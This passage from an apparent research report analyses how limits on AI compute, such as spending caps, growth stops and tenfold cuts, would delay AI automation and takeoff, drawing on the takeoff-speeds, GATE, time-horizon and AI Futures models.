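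Two other loops run through the economy and chip research. Automation raises world output, and a larger economy spends more on chips. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI contributes more to spending growth than rising human investment does once AI has automated about 45% of tasks, compared with about 25% for software and hardware research (before counting bottlenecks). A binding limit on spending breaks the economic loop altogether, since extra output can no longer buy extra compute. A limit on manufacturing has a similar effect on the chip research loop, because a better chip design is useless until a factory produces it. Neither limit breaks the software loop, because developers can apply a better algorithm at once to every chip they already own.

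A growth stop could therefore slow progress much less late in the takeoff. The formula above fails when $rf$ reaches 1, which happens at 80% automation if $r$ is 1.25. Beyond that point, software progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson puts the chance of this at about 65% once AI does all the research, and expects the acceleration to last for two to three orders of magnitude of software progress before limits on experiments or diminishing returns end it. He lowered his estimate from 85% because experiments need compute and some new algorithms help only on larger machines.

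A level cut would still slow research at this stage if training AI took relatively little compute. In one of Davidson's examples, full automation takes $10^{32}$ FLOP, and a tenth of the training compute then runs 100 million AI researchers. If doubling software efficiency takes four million researcher-years, they would need about two weeks, or about five months with a tenth of the compute. The true difference would be smaller, because large numbers of researchers working at once duplicate each other's efforts. Davidson roughly guesses that, with this duplication, a tenfold cut in AI researchers reduces useful research by a factor of only 4.6. If the training requirement were $10^{36}$ FLOP, there would be so many more AI researchers before the cut that it might have little noticeable effect.

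### If AI is easier to build, a limit has less time to act

Some forecasters think $10^{36}$ FLOP is far too high, so Davidson also ran the simulations with a median requirement of about $10^{31}$. The median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. A restriction with a slowdown factor of 1.3 would add about ten months to the longer takeoff and six months to the shorter one.

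A lower requirement shortens takeoff in two ways. It limits the gap between the 20% milestone and full automation, because that milestone must lie beyond what AI can already do. Also, the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers can scale up quickly without waiting for new chips. In 2022 the largest run could have grown by three to four orders of magnitude before reaching 10% of world compute. Davidson expected this room to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030, as training runs grew faster than the chip supply.

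In the fastest version, one company buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a model with 100 times more compute than any before it. If the gap is a factor of 100 or less, that run could cross it. A ban on new chip factories would do almost nothing to prevent this, because the chips would come from existing factories.

A cap on the share of world compute that one training run can use would do much more. In the simplified model without automation, developers cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in about 2.5 years if they can gain one of those orders of magnitude by concentrating chips, and in 5 years if they can't. For a gap of four, the cap lengthens the crossing from 7.5 years to 10, a proportionally smaller delay. So the easier AI is to build, the more a restriction depends on controlling how developers use existing chips rather than on slowing the production of new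 ones. Such a cap also leaves room for a sudden scale-up, which becomes a danger if governments later lift the cap.

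## What do investment limits do in economic models of automation?

Davidson's model takes the growth of chip spending as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* instead calculates how much the world should spend, by weighing the cost of chips and research against the value of the work AI will later do. A policy that makes chips more expensive or AI less useful therefore changes how much *GATE*'s simulated economy invests.

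Epoch AI hasn't published a run with a policy limit, but the model's cost formula implies that a tenfold cut in chip spending would reduce the number of chips added by a factor of only 2 to 2.5. The default run is a poor baseline because its investment is dozens of times higher than what companies really spend. A separate Epoch AI analysis offers a more realistic baseline, in which long construction times cut the growth rate of a developer's compute by almost half without any policy.

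### From spending to output

Chip spending in *GATE* adds to a stock of compute, $Q$, measured in operations per year. About 30% of the stock wears out each year, an estimate based on chip failures in the Titan supercomputer. A complete ban on new chips would therefore halve the world's compute in about two years, and even a policy meant only to stop growth would have to allow enough production to replace the chips that fail.

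Research spending improves hardware and software. Better hardware affects only new chips, while better software makes every existing chip more productive. Software efficiency follows the research law described earlier, but with research effort proportional to $I^{\lambda}$, where $I$ is annual spending on software research. Chips aren't an input, so a chip limit can't slow software research directly. It might even speed it up slightly, if money moves from chips into research. At the default $\lambda$ of 0.14, ten times as much money makes software improve only 1.4 times as fast.

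Effective compute then goes either to training AI or to running it. Let $E$ be the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upwards because AI can do harder tasks if it thinks for longer. With the default settings, the share of tasks that AI can do is roughly

$$f = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\log_{10} E - 30.6}{5.9}$$

for $E$ between $10^{30.6}$ and $10^{36.5}$ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in this range automates another 15% of all tasks. The compute left for running AI determines how many AI workers there are. One worker needs $10^{15}$ operations a year for the easiest task and $10^{24}$ for the hardest.

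Output depends on labour $T$, which combines human and AI work, and on ordinary capital $K$:

$$Y = A\, T^{0.65} K^{0.35}$$

The tasks within $T$ depend on each other, so the ones AI can't do limit how much automating the others raises output. In an Epoch AI example with slightly weaker bottlenecks than the default, unlimited labour on a third of all tasks raises output by a factor of only 2.25.

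A single "social planner" divides each year's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner chooses these shares to maximize the total value people get from consumption over time, giving less weight to later years. As AI automates more tasks, output grows, and the planner can invest more.

### What holds investment back

Adjustment costs are the main brake. If $V$ is the value of the existing stock of chips at list price, and $x$ is the amount of compute added in a year as a fraction of that stock, the default cost is

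$$\text{spending} = V \times \frac{(1 + 2x)^4 - 1}{8}$$

The 2 is a timescale in years, based on how long it takes to build a chip factory. The exponent of 4 reflects a judgement that chip production is much harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which the model uses an exponent of 2. The table applies the formula to the model's starting values for 2025, which are a stock of $10^{28}$ operations a year and a list price of one dollar per $10^{18}$ operations a year.

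| Chip spending in the first year | Compute added, relative to the stock | Net growth of the stock | Average cost, relative to list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$20 billion | 0.5 | 22% | 4x |
| \$200 billion | 1.3 | 98% | 16x |
| \$2 trillion | 2.7 | 236% | 75x |
| \$20 trillion | 5.1 | 482% | 390x |

Under this formula, a thousand times more spending buys only ten times more compute. The formula is probably too steep, or its starting stock too small, because it implies that buyers paid 16 times the list price when spending was \$200 billion, roughly what Epoch AI assumes the world spent in 2024. Nobody was paying that much. Still, suppliers do keep part of any surge in spending. *Hyperscalers Hit \$700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Meta raised its 2026 spending forecast partly because of higher component and data center costs. According to Techzine's *Quarterly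 results*, Samsung expects the AI memory shortage to widen in 2027, and its profit margin has reached a record 72%.

Physical limits on compute matter much later. The model caps the world's usable compute at $2 \times 10^{38}$ operations a year, twenty billion times the starting stock. The most efficient chips possible could perform that many operations using 1% of the Earth's energy budget.

The software ceiling is much closer. By default, software can become at most 10,000 times more efficient than in 2025. If compute stayed at its starting level, a training run that used all of it, with software already at the ceiling, would still take about a century to reach full automation. With a ceiling of $10^8$, the top of the paper's range, the same run would take less than a week. Epoch AI calls the software ceiling parameter "highly speculative".

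Investors may also doubt that AI will ever do most jobs. In an optional setting, the planner considers several levels at which automation might stop. Each time AI passes one of these levels, the planner rules it out and invests more. Doubt therefore reduces early investment but fades as AI improves, whereas a legal cap remains until someone changes it.

### How a policy limit would enter

A spending cap would limit the left side of the cost formula. Cutting chip spending from \$2 trillion to \$200 billion, for example, would only halve the compute added that year, because the cut removes the most expensive purchases first.

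A tax that doubled the price of chips would have the same effect as halving the budget. At \$200 billion of total spending, it would reduce the compute added by 22%, though the planner might then raise or lower spending. To represent limits on manufacturing, a user could lengthen the timescale. Raising it from two years to four, the top of the permitted range, would reduce the compute added by 37% at the same spending. A user could also lower the physical ceiling to represent a worldwide cap on compute, but the lowest ceiling the interactive version allows is far above today's level.

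The paper mentions caps on training runs and taxes on hardware as possible experiments. Under a training cap, the planner could still use the remaining compute to run AI. Under the model's default settings, using up to 100,000 times more inference compute can substitute for a training run about 300 times larger, so AI could perform well above the level set by the cap on tasks valuable enough to justify the cost.

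Expectations would also change the result. A permanent training cap would stop AI from automating more tasks, which would make new chips less valuable and reduce investment even where the law allowed it. If governments announced a limit on chip purchases several years in advance, the planner might instead buy more chips before it took effect.

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub argues that taxes and subsidies would be easy to add to the model and could have large effects on timelines. He also points out that AI research can cause harm that developers don't pay for, such as biological hazards and loss of control over weapons. Because the model leaves these harms out, it can estimate how much output a limit would forgo but not how much safer it would make people.

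### What the published runs show

A cautious scenario in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) comes closest to a constrained run. It reduces the returns that the planner expects from research, gives a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and prevents workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs.

| Result | Default run | Cautious run |
|---|---|---|
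| Initial AI investment, share of world output | 24% | About 15% (without the limit on moving workers) |
| Economic growth per year | Over 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks | 12% once AI can do 40% of tasks |
| When growth passes 30% a year | At 50% to 70% automation | Around full automation |

In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. With median parameters, the model reaches full automation in 2034, according to AI Futures Project. Epoch AI gives no date for the cautious run, but its launch post for *GATE* says that even conservative assumptions allow enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

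These runs provide little evidence about the effect of a spending limit, because the cautious run changes three things at once. Lower investment may explain only a small part of its slower growth. If all AI investment went into chips, cutting it from 24% to 15% of world output would reduce the compute added in the first year by only about 12%.

### Optimal and actual spending

The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is \$25 trillion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to make \$720 billion to \$740 billion of capital investments in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). *Hyperscaler capex > \$600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025) estimates that about 75% of such spending goes into AI infrastructure, so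 the AI part is around \$550 billion, or half a percent of world output. The model's figure is about 45 times higher, and even the cautious run starts about 30 times higher. The comparison is rough, since other companies invest too and the model's figure includes research.

Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. Companies may expect to keep only a small share of the benefits, or may fear regulation and special taxes. Robots for physical work may also cost more than the model assumes. Potlogea and Ho think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

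This gap makes the default run a misleading baseline for studying restrictions. A cap on AI investment at 1% of world output would cut the planner's initial spending by a factor of 24, but it would not have affected the four companies in 2026. Comparing the capped and default runs would therefore mostly measure the loss of investment that nobody was going to make.

Because the model has a single planner, it has no rival companies or countries and can't simulate a race or the denial of chips to one country. It also leaves out shortages of training data. In *On Not Feeling the AGI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticises it for ignoring regulatory, legal and social obstacles, which may matter most if there is no rapid takeoff. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the model as having more than forty parameters and optional settings that can make it numerically unstable.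 The model is more useful for showing how investment would respond to a policy than for estimating a delay in years.

### How much compute growth may slow without any policy

In the cost formula, more spending can always buy faster growth, but construction is less flexible. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time, the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it, for different amounts of compute investment by one developer.

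| What sets the pace | Compute investment | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under \$30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | \$30 million to \$1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data center | \$3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | \$10 billion to \$30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | \$30 billion | 2 |
| Building an advanced chip factory | \$300 billion | 4 to 5 |

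Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will probably expand in steps and check after each one whether the new AI earns enough to justify the next. Longer lead times delay that evidence.

OpenAI probably had more than \$15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its compute stock was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5x a year from 2025.

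The slowdown applies to a developer's total compute. Training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of their chips. After that, the growth of training runs would slow too, and a shortage of compute for experiments could make new algorithms harder to find.

The size of the effect is uncertain. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one or two years is typical, and a government could pay for a large expansion without waiting for returns. Better tests might also let investors judge an AI system's value before its release. Epoch AI's figures are slightly inconsistent, since the article's closing paragraph suggests that lead times might grow by four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", while the figure elsewhere is a year.

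Spending had not slowed by late 2026. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies spent over \$210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. But Microsoft cut its forecast by \$5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and compute is growing more slowly than spending on it because component prices are rising.

Lead times also delay the effect of some restrictions. If governments banned new chip factories, those already under construction would still open, and chip output might not fall below its expected path for four or five years.

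Whether a restriction seems to work can depend on the baseline. A treaty that limited the growth of each developer's compute to 1.5x a year would delay OpenAI's trillion-dollar cluster by about five years compared with growth of 2.2x a year. But if Epoch AI is right about lead times, the treaty would hardly delay the cluster at all.

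## What if compute stops growing?

If compute stopped growing, AI progress would eventually stop too, according to the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a research note by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. In the AI Futures Model, progress would continue, but much more slowly. The delay to an Automated Coder in that model depends heavily on when growth stops, falling from about nine years for a stop at the start of 2027 to about one year for a stop at the start of 2029.

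### Why time horizons might keep pace with compute

METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew at a steady rate over those years, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker attribute the growth in time horizon to the growth in compute.

Their model has two equations. Let $h$ be the time horizon and $X$ experiment compute, with $C$ and $S$ again standing for training compute and software efficiency:

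$$h = F(C \times S) \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto \frac{X^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}}$$

In the first, the horizon is some function $F$ of effective compute alone. The second is the research law from earlier, with experiment compute as the only input. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much running more experiments speeds up research.

Suppose a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by $\gamma$%. The horizon's growth rate is then $\gamma$ times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software. Software can grow steadily only if the top and bottom of the research law grow equally fast, which happens when software grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as experiment compute. If developers also split their R&D compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both parts grow at the same rate $g$, and the horizon grows at the rate

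$$g_h = \gamma \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

Since $g_h$ and $g$ were both roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, $\gamma$ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the horizon's growth will remain proportional to compute growth. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45 and take $\lambda/\beta$ to be about 0.95, so larger training runs and better software each account for roughly half of the horizon's growth.

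Setting $g$ to zero makes $g_h$ zero only in the long run. The derivation ignores the time software growth takes to adjust to a new rate of compute growth. That is reasonable for a mild slowdown, because the adjustment takes months when compute is still growing quickly. After a complete stop, it takes far longer. At the values used earlier, software growth would fall to half its old rate in about 1.7 years, a quarter in five years and an eighth in twelve. Time horizons would keep lengthening throughout, but more and more slowly.

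### The missing researchers

Leaving labour out of the research law rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating pace without more compute. In this model, a million AI researchers would find new algorithms no faster than a hundred, because progress depends only on the compute used for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly to keep the mathematics simple. They accept that their forecasts hold only while compute is the main bottleneck.

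An appendix adds human researchers to the model, which hardly changes the result. With them included, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so a full stop would remove about 90% of it. Labour has little effect, despite getting two thirds of the weight in research, because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6x a year, much more slowly than its compute, and because half of the horizon's growth comes from training runs, which labour doesn't affect. But the calculation covers only people a company hires, and AI workers could multiply much faster than human staff.

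Inputs other than experiment compute may already matter. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the central estimate is about right, proportionality between experiment compute and progress is a worse guide to the next few years than it was to the last six.

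### A test on two families of models

The derivation requires the logarithm of time horizon to be a linear function of the logarithm of training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this on two language model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family vary in size but were trained in nearly the same way, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores.

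They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, letting each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in time horizon (shared-slope $R^2$ = 0.906).

The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicts, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the biggest had too little data for its size and used its compute inefficiently. Replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error raised $R^2$ to 0.949.

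The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and some bending remains after the adjustment. It also tests only the first equation, because comparing models that share the same algorithms can't show how experiment compute affects the discovery of new ones. That effect accounts for half of the predicted slowdown.

### Delays under OpenAI's spending forecast

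To get dates, the three researchers had to project future compute. They used OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, then assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate and that chips would keep improving as quickly as before. In this projection, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly, without any policy to slow it.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
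|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them remains when it begins. If progress halved in speed at the start of 2028, a milestone otherwise due at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due at the start of 2033 would arrive five years late. For the same reason, the delays are sensitive to the bend in the data. When the researchers let $\gamma$ decline as compute grows, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

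Faster progress before 2028 would shrink the delays, and the slowdown would not delay any milestone that AI reaches before then. In early 2026 the best measured horizon rose from about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to about twelve, for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the long-run trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the newer model precisely, so the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

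### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model includes both labour and compute, so it allows for a software intelligence explosion but does not guarantee one. The AI Futures Project divides its forecast into three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). In the second, AI also acquires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the top human researcher's taste and makes human AI researchers obsolete. In the third stage, AI improves itself, possibly as far as superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

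Some simulated takeoffs from SAR to superintelligence last only months. In others, the acceleration fades and superintelligence doesn't arrive until compute has grown. The fastest takeoffs usually involve what the group calls a taste-only singularity, in which improving taste makes each doubling of capability quicker than the last, even without more chips or better coding. Stopping compute growth would matter least in those cases.

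In the model, research effort depends much more on experiment compute than on coding labour. Near today's levels, ten times more experiment compute produces about 2.5 times the research effort, an estimate that draws on interviews and surveys. A hundred times more coding labour only doubles it. Adding coding labour alone can't raise research effort by more than a factor of 15, because the coders run out of compute for their experiments.

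In August 2026 the group added two alternatives to time horizons for setting the effective compute required for an AC. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version of the second uses Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates that engineers work 2 times as fast with AI, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an AC corresponds to a speed-up of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028.

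The group's forecasts have moved earlier during 2026. The table shows each forecaster's median date for an AC, from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecaster | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Brendan Halstead | | | January 2029 |
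| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Judgement played a part in these shifts. AI Futures Project explains that in April, for instance, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an AC would need at 80% reliability from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In November, METR's estimate for Anthropic led the whole group to forecast that even an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow AI progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of that at under 50%, "but not so far under".

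### Stopping growth in 2027 or 2029

The modellers also tried two stops in compute growth, using Kokotajlo's parameters from when his AC date was still 2030. Each stop freezes training and experiment compute at the levels reached when it begins.

| Result | No stop | Stop at the start of 2027 | Stop at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC arrives | Early 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Wait for an AC, counted from the stop | | About 12 years instead of 3.2 | 2.2 years instead of 1.2 |
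| From AC to superintelligence | 1.33 years | Well over 5 years | About 4 years |

The earlier stop slows progress towards an AC by a factor of about four, and the later stop slows it by a factor of less than two. Their effects differ less after the AC. The earlier stop makes the final stretch at least four times as long as it would have been, and the later stop makes it three times as long.

Together, the two periods put superintelligence in mid-2031 without a stop, in early 2035 with the later stop and after 2044 with the earlier one. Most of the delay from the later stop comes after the AC, when AI is already doing all of the coding. The earlier stop delays the AC itself by nine years.

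### Why the effect builds up slowly

Unlike a sudden cut, a growth stop slows research only as the developer falls further behind the compute it would otherwise have had. A simplified calculation reproduces the factor of four. Experiment compute is growing about 3x a year, and the group expects this to slow to 2x by 2030. Since ten times more compute gives 2.5 times the effort, compute growth raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 each year. Human labour, which grows between 1.5x and 2x a year, raises it by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. Taking 1.4 and 1.15 as typical values, compute's share of the growth in research effort is

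$$\frac{\log 1.4}{\log 1.4 + \log 1.15} \approx 70\%$$

After a stop, research effort grows at 30% of its old rate, and software growth drifts down towards 30% of its old rate as well. Solving the research law with these numbers gives the speed of software progress $t$ years after the stop, as a fraction of what it would have been:

$$\frac{0.3}{1 - 0.7\,e^{-0.14t}}$$

Software progress runs at 76% of normal speed after one year, 46% after five and 34% after twelve. It averages just under half of normal speed over those twelve years. If software and training compute normally each supply half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute stops growing at once, total progress averages about a quarter of normal speed over the same period.

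The equal split is a rough guess. Software supplies most of the progress in the majority of the group's simulations, and if its share were 60%, the slowdown factor would be 3.3 instead of 4. The calculation also leaves out automation. AI coders add labour that doesn't depend on new chips, but adding more of them makes experiment compute scarcer.

Under the same formula, software progresses at an average of 77% of normal speed over the 2.2 years after the later stop. That alone would make the total slowdown factor about 2.6, still above the 1.8 in the full model. Part of the difference is probably that compute is growing more slowly by 2029, so stopping it removes less growth. Automation may explain more of it, because AI is doing much of the coding by then. At the group's growth rates, a developer that stops growing its compute in 2029 would also have four to nine times as much experiment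 compute as one that stopped in 2027.

After the AC arrives, coding labour is plentiful and compute is the scarce input. By then, the stop's effect on software has also been building up for some time. For both reasons, even a late stop can triple the length of the takeoff. The true factor may be somewhat higher, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing better chips. That contribution would probably shorten an unrestricted takeoff, but developers couldn't benefit from it under a growth stop.

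The two models in this section predict fairly similar long-run slowdowns if compute stops growing. The AI Futures Model's parameters imply that total progress would eventually fall to about 15% of its normal speed, not counting automation. The time-horizon note implies about 10%, with human researchers included.

### How soon is too late to delay an AC?

The calendar dates in the growth-stop runs are already out of date. How far away the AC is when growth stops matters more, and forecasters now expect the AC sooner. With Kokotajlo's August median, a stop at the start of 2027 would come only ten months before the AC. This would resemble the later run, where growth stops 14 months before the AC was expected and delays it by about a year. With Lifland's August median, the same stop would come three years before the AC, much as in the earlier run, and the delay could be many years. By November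 the whole group expected an SAR in 2027, so a stop at the start of that year would come late on every member's forecast and would mainly lengthen the takeoff.

The version of the model used for the runs also has known faults. Before November, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implies, and Lifland and colleagues haven't settled on an explanation. If AI labour contributes more to research than the model assumed, compute supplies less than 70% of the growth in research effort, and a halt in compute growth would slow software progress less than the runs suggest.

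The model could also err in the opposite direction, by understating how much progress a stop in compute growth would prevent. AI Futures Project did not update the model's compute inputs between December 2025 and August 2026, and Halstead came to expect more investment during that time. If compute would otherwise grow faster than the model assumes, stopping its growth would prevent more progress.

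## What if a developer has a tenth of the compute?

A level cut, unlike a growth stop, takes away chips that a developer already has, so training and experiments slow down immediately. In simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a developer that loses 90% of its R&D compute takes about six times as long to get through the takeoff (80% interval 3.5 to 8 times).

The comparison is between two developers whose inputs have stopped growing, one with all the compute it had at the first milestone and the other with a tenth. The factor of six therefore comes on top of the slowdown from the freeze itself. In the later growth-stop run, a freeze 14 months before the Automated Coder (AC) was due lengthened the time between AC and superintelligence from 1.33 years to about four. If the two effects multiplied, a tenfold cut in compute at the same time as the freeze would lengthen it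 to about 24 years. This is a rough guide because that run used an older way of counting effective compute.

A cut would set the developer back much less if its compute then started growing again. If it tripled every year, it would return to its old level in about two years.

### Why older models misjudge a sudden cut

The models described so far multiply accumulated training compute by today's software efficiency, which works better for gradual changes than for a sudden cut. Modeling the cut by dividing the accumulated total by ten makes capability fall tenfold immediately, which exaggerates the slowdown because the developer still has its best AI model. If the total instead grows more slowly, progress slows by half at most. That understates the slowdown, because the calculation treats each new algorithm as improving past training runs without using any more compute.

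The modified model avoids both errors by adding up effective compute as the developer spends it:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = T \times S$$

Here $T$ is the current rate of training compute and $S$ is software efficiency. Suppose $T$ is constant and $S$ grows tenfold a year. This is roughly the current rate assumed in the analysis, though it is above the safety report's range of 2x to 6x. If last year's training added 1 unit of effective compute, all earlier years together added 0.11. Without a cut, next year adds 10 units and the total grows tenfold. A tenfold cut in compute reduces next year's addition to 1 unit, so the total less than doubles.

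The following year adds 10 units, which multiplies the total by 5.7, and the year after that adds 100, which multiplies it by 9.3. Growth is then almost back to normal, and the developer has lost about a year. This example assumes that software improves as fast as before, but running fewer experiments would slow it down, so growth would recover only partially.

### Deriving the slowdown factor

Let $g$ be the growth rate of effective compute, which equals $TS/E$. If $T$ falls by a factor of $X$, so does $g$, immediately. From then on, with $T$ constant,

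$$\frac{dg}{dt} = g\,(s - g)$$

where $s$ is the growth rate of software efficiency. As long as $g$ is below $s$ it rises, and it settles when the two are equal. In the long run, then, AI progress is as fast as software progress, and the slowdown depends on how much the cut slows software.

Software slows for two reasons. The developer does less research, by a factor of $m$. It also has less training compute, so it needs better software to reach the same capability, and by then further improvements are harder to find. Under the research law, $s = R/S^{\beta}$. Comparing the two developers at the same capability gives the slowdown factor $N$:

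$$N = m\left(\frac{S_{\text{cut}}}{S_{\text{full}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

Once growth has settled, $s = TS/E$ for each developer, so the ratio of their software at equal $E$ is $X/N$. Substituting this gives

$$N = \left(m\,X^{\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}$$

The formula gives sensible results at both extremes. If ideas never get harder to find, $\beta$ is zero and the slowdown equals the fall in research effort, $m$. If they get harder to find extremely quickly, better software can't make up for the lost training compute, and a tenfold cut makes progress ten times slower.

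In the AI Futures Model, ten times more experiment compute yields an estimated 2.5 times the research effort, which suggests an $m$ of 2.5 for a tenfold cut. The table shows the result for different values of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Returns to software research, $r$ | Extra software needed for the same capability | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 4x | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5x | 4.0 |
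| 1 | 1 | 2x | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6x | 6.3 |
| Very large | Near 0 | None | 10 |

With $\beta$ at 1, for example, the smaller developer does 2.5 times less research and needs twice as much software efficiency, which makes each improvement twice as hard to find. Together, these make its progress five times slower.

To get the simulations' median of six with $m$ at 2.5, $\beta$ would have to be about 1.7. A larger fall in research effort would also produce it, since the slowdown factor is 6.3 with $m$ at 5 and $\beta$ at 0.5. The larger fall seems the more likely explanation during takeoff, when AI coders are plentiful and research is limited mostly by experiments. Human and AI labour matter more before then, and the median falls to about five if the cut comes two years before the AC. With median parameters, the factor stays between 5.2 and about 6 whatever the capability level at the time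 of the cut.

Most of the uncertainty in the simulations comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving today. That rate helps to estimate $\beta$, because faster software progress from the same growth in research implies that ideas are getting harder to find more slowly. The other important parameter is how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute.

The calculation also treats all training as one continuous run. Developers sometimes start again from scratch, for instance to use a new architecture, and this takes much longer with a tenth of the chips. The true slowdown is therefore probably somewhat larger.

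### A lower estimate for a smaller cut

A simpler forum calculation gives a slowdown of only 3.5. It concerns a fivefold cut, however, and covers only algorithmic progress.

The calculation first assumes that humans do the research and that their output is proportional to the square root of compute, so a fivefold cut makes algorithmic progress 2.2 times slower. The survey behind AI 2027 implies an exponent of 0.43 instead of 0.5, which would make progress 2 times slower. If AI does all the research, the cut also reduces the number of AI researchers. Having fewer researchers is less harmful than having slower ones, so the calculation adds only 0.25 to the exponent, which makes progress 3.3 times slower (5^0.75). The forecaster rounded this up to 3.5 because experiments may matter more once research is automated, and because less compute might also slow each AI researcher.

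For a tenfold cut in compute, the same exponents imply that research effort immediately falls by a factor of 5.6. This is close to the simulations' figure of six, but it is only the $m$ in the formula and leaves out the smaller training runs and the extra software needed to compensate for them. With $m$ at 5.6 and $\beta$ at 1, the formula gives a slowdown of 7.5, which is near the top of the simulations' interval.

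Other forum estimates suggest that ten times *more* compute during an intelligence explosion would give a speed-up of between 4x and 8x. All of these estimates rest on guesses about how research output varies with compute, so they don't provide the independent evidence that an experiment would. Nobody has observed a leading developer working with a tenth of its chips.

The delay from a cut in compute depends on when the cut happens. A reader of the six-times analysis used AI Futures Project's treatment of software to model military strikes that destroy 90% of a leading developer's present and future compute and also damage the chip supply chain. In this model, the strikes delay superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but the delay shrinks towards six months as the strikes get closer to when a superintelligence would have finished training.

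### What if the developer moves its remaining chips?

The factor of six assumes that the developer cuts compute for training, experiments and AI researchers by the same proportion. The developer might do better by cutting some of these less than others. Final training runs account for only about 10% of R&D compute, according to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay on policies for slowing AI.

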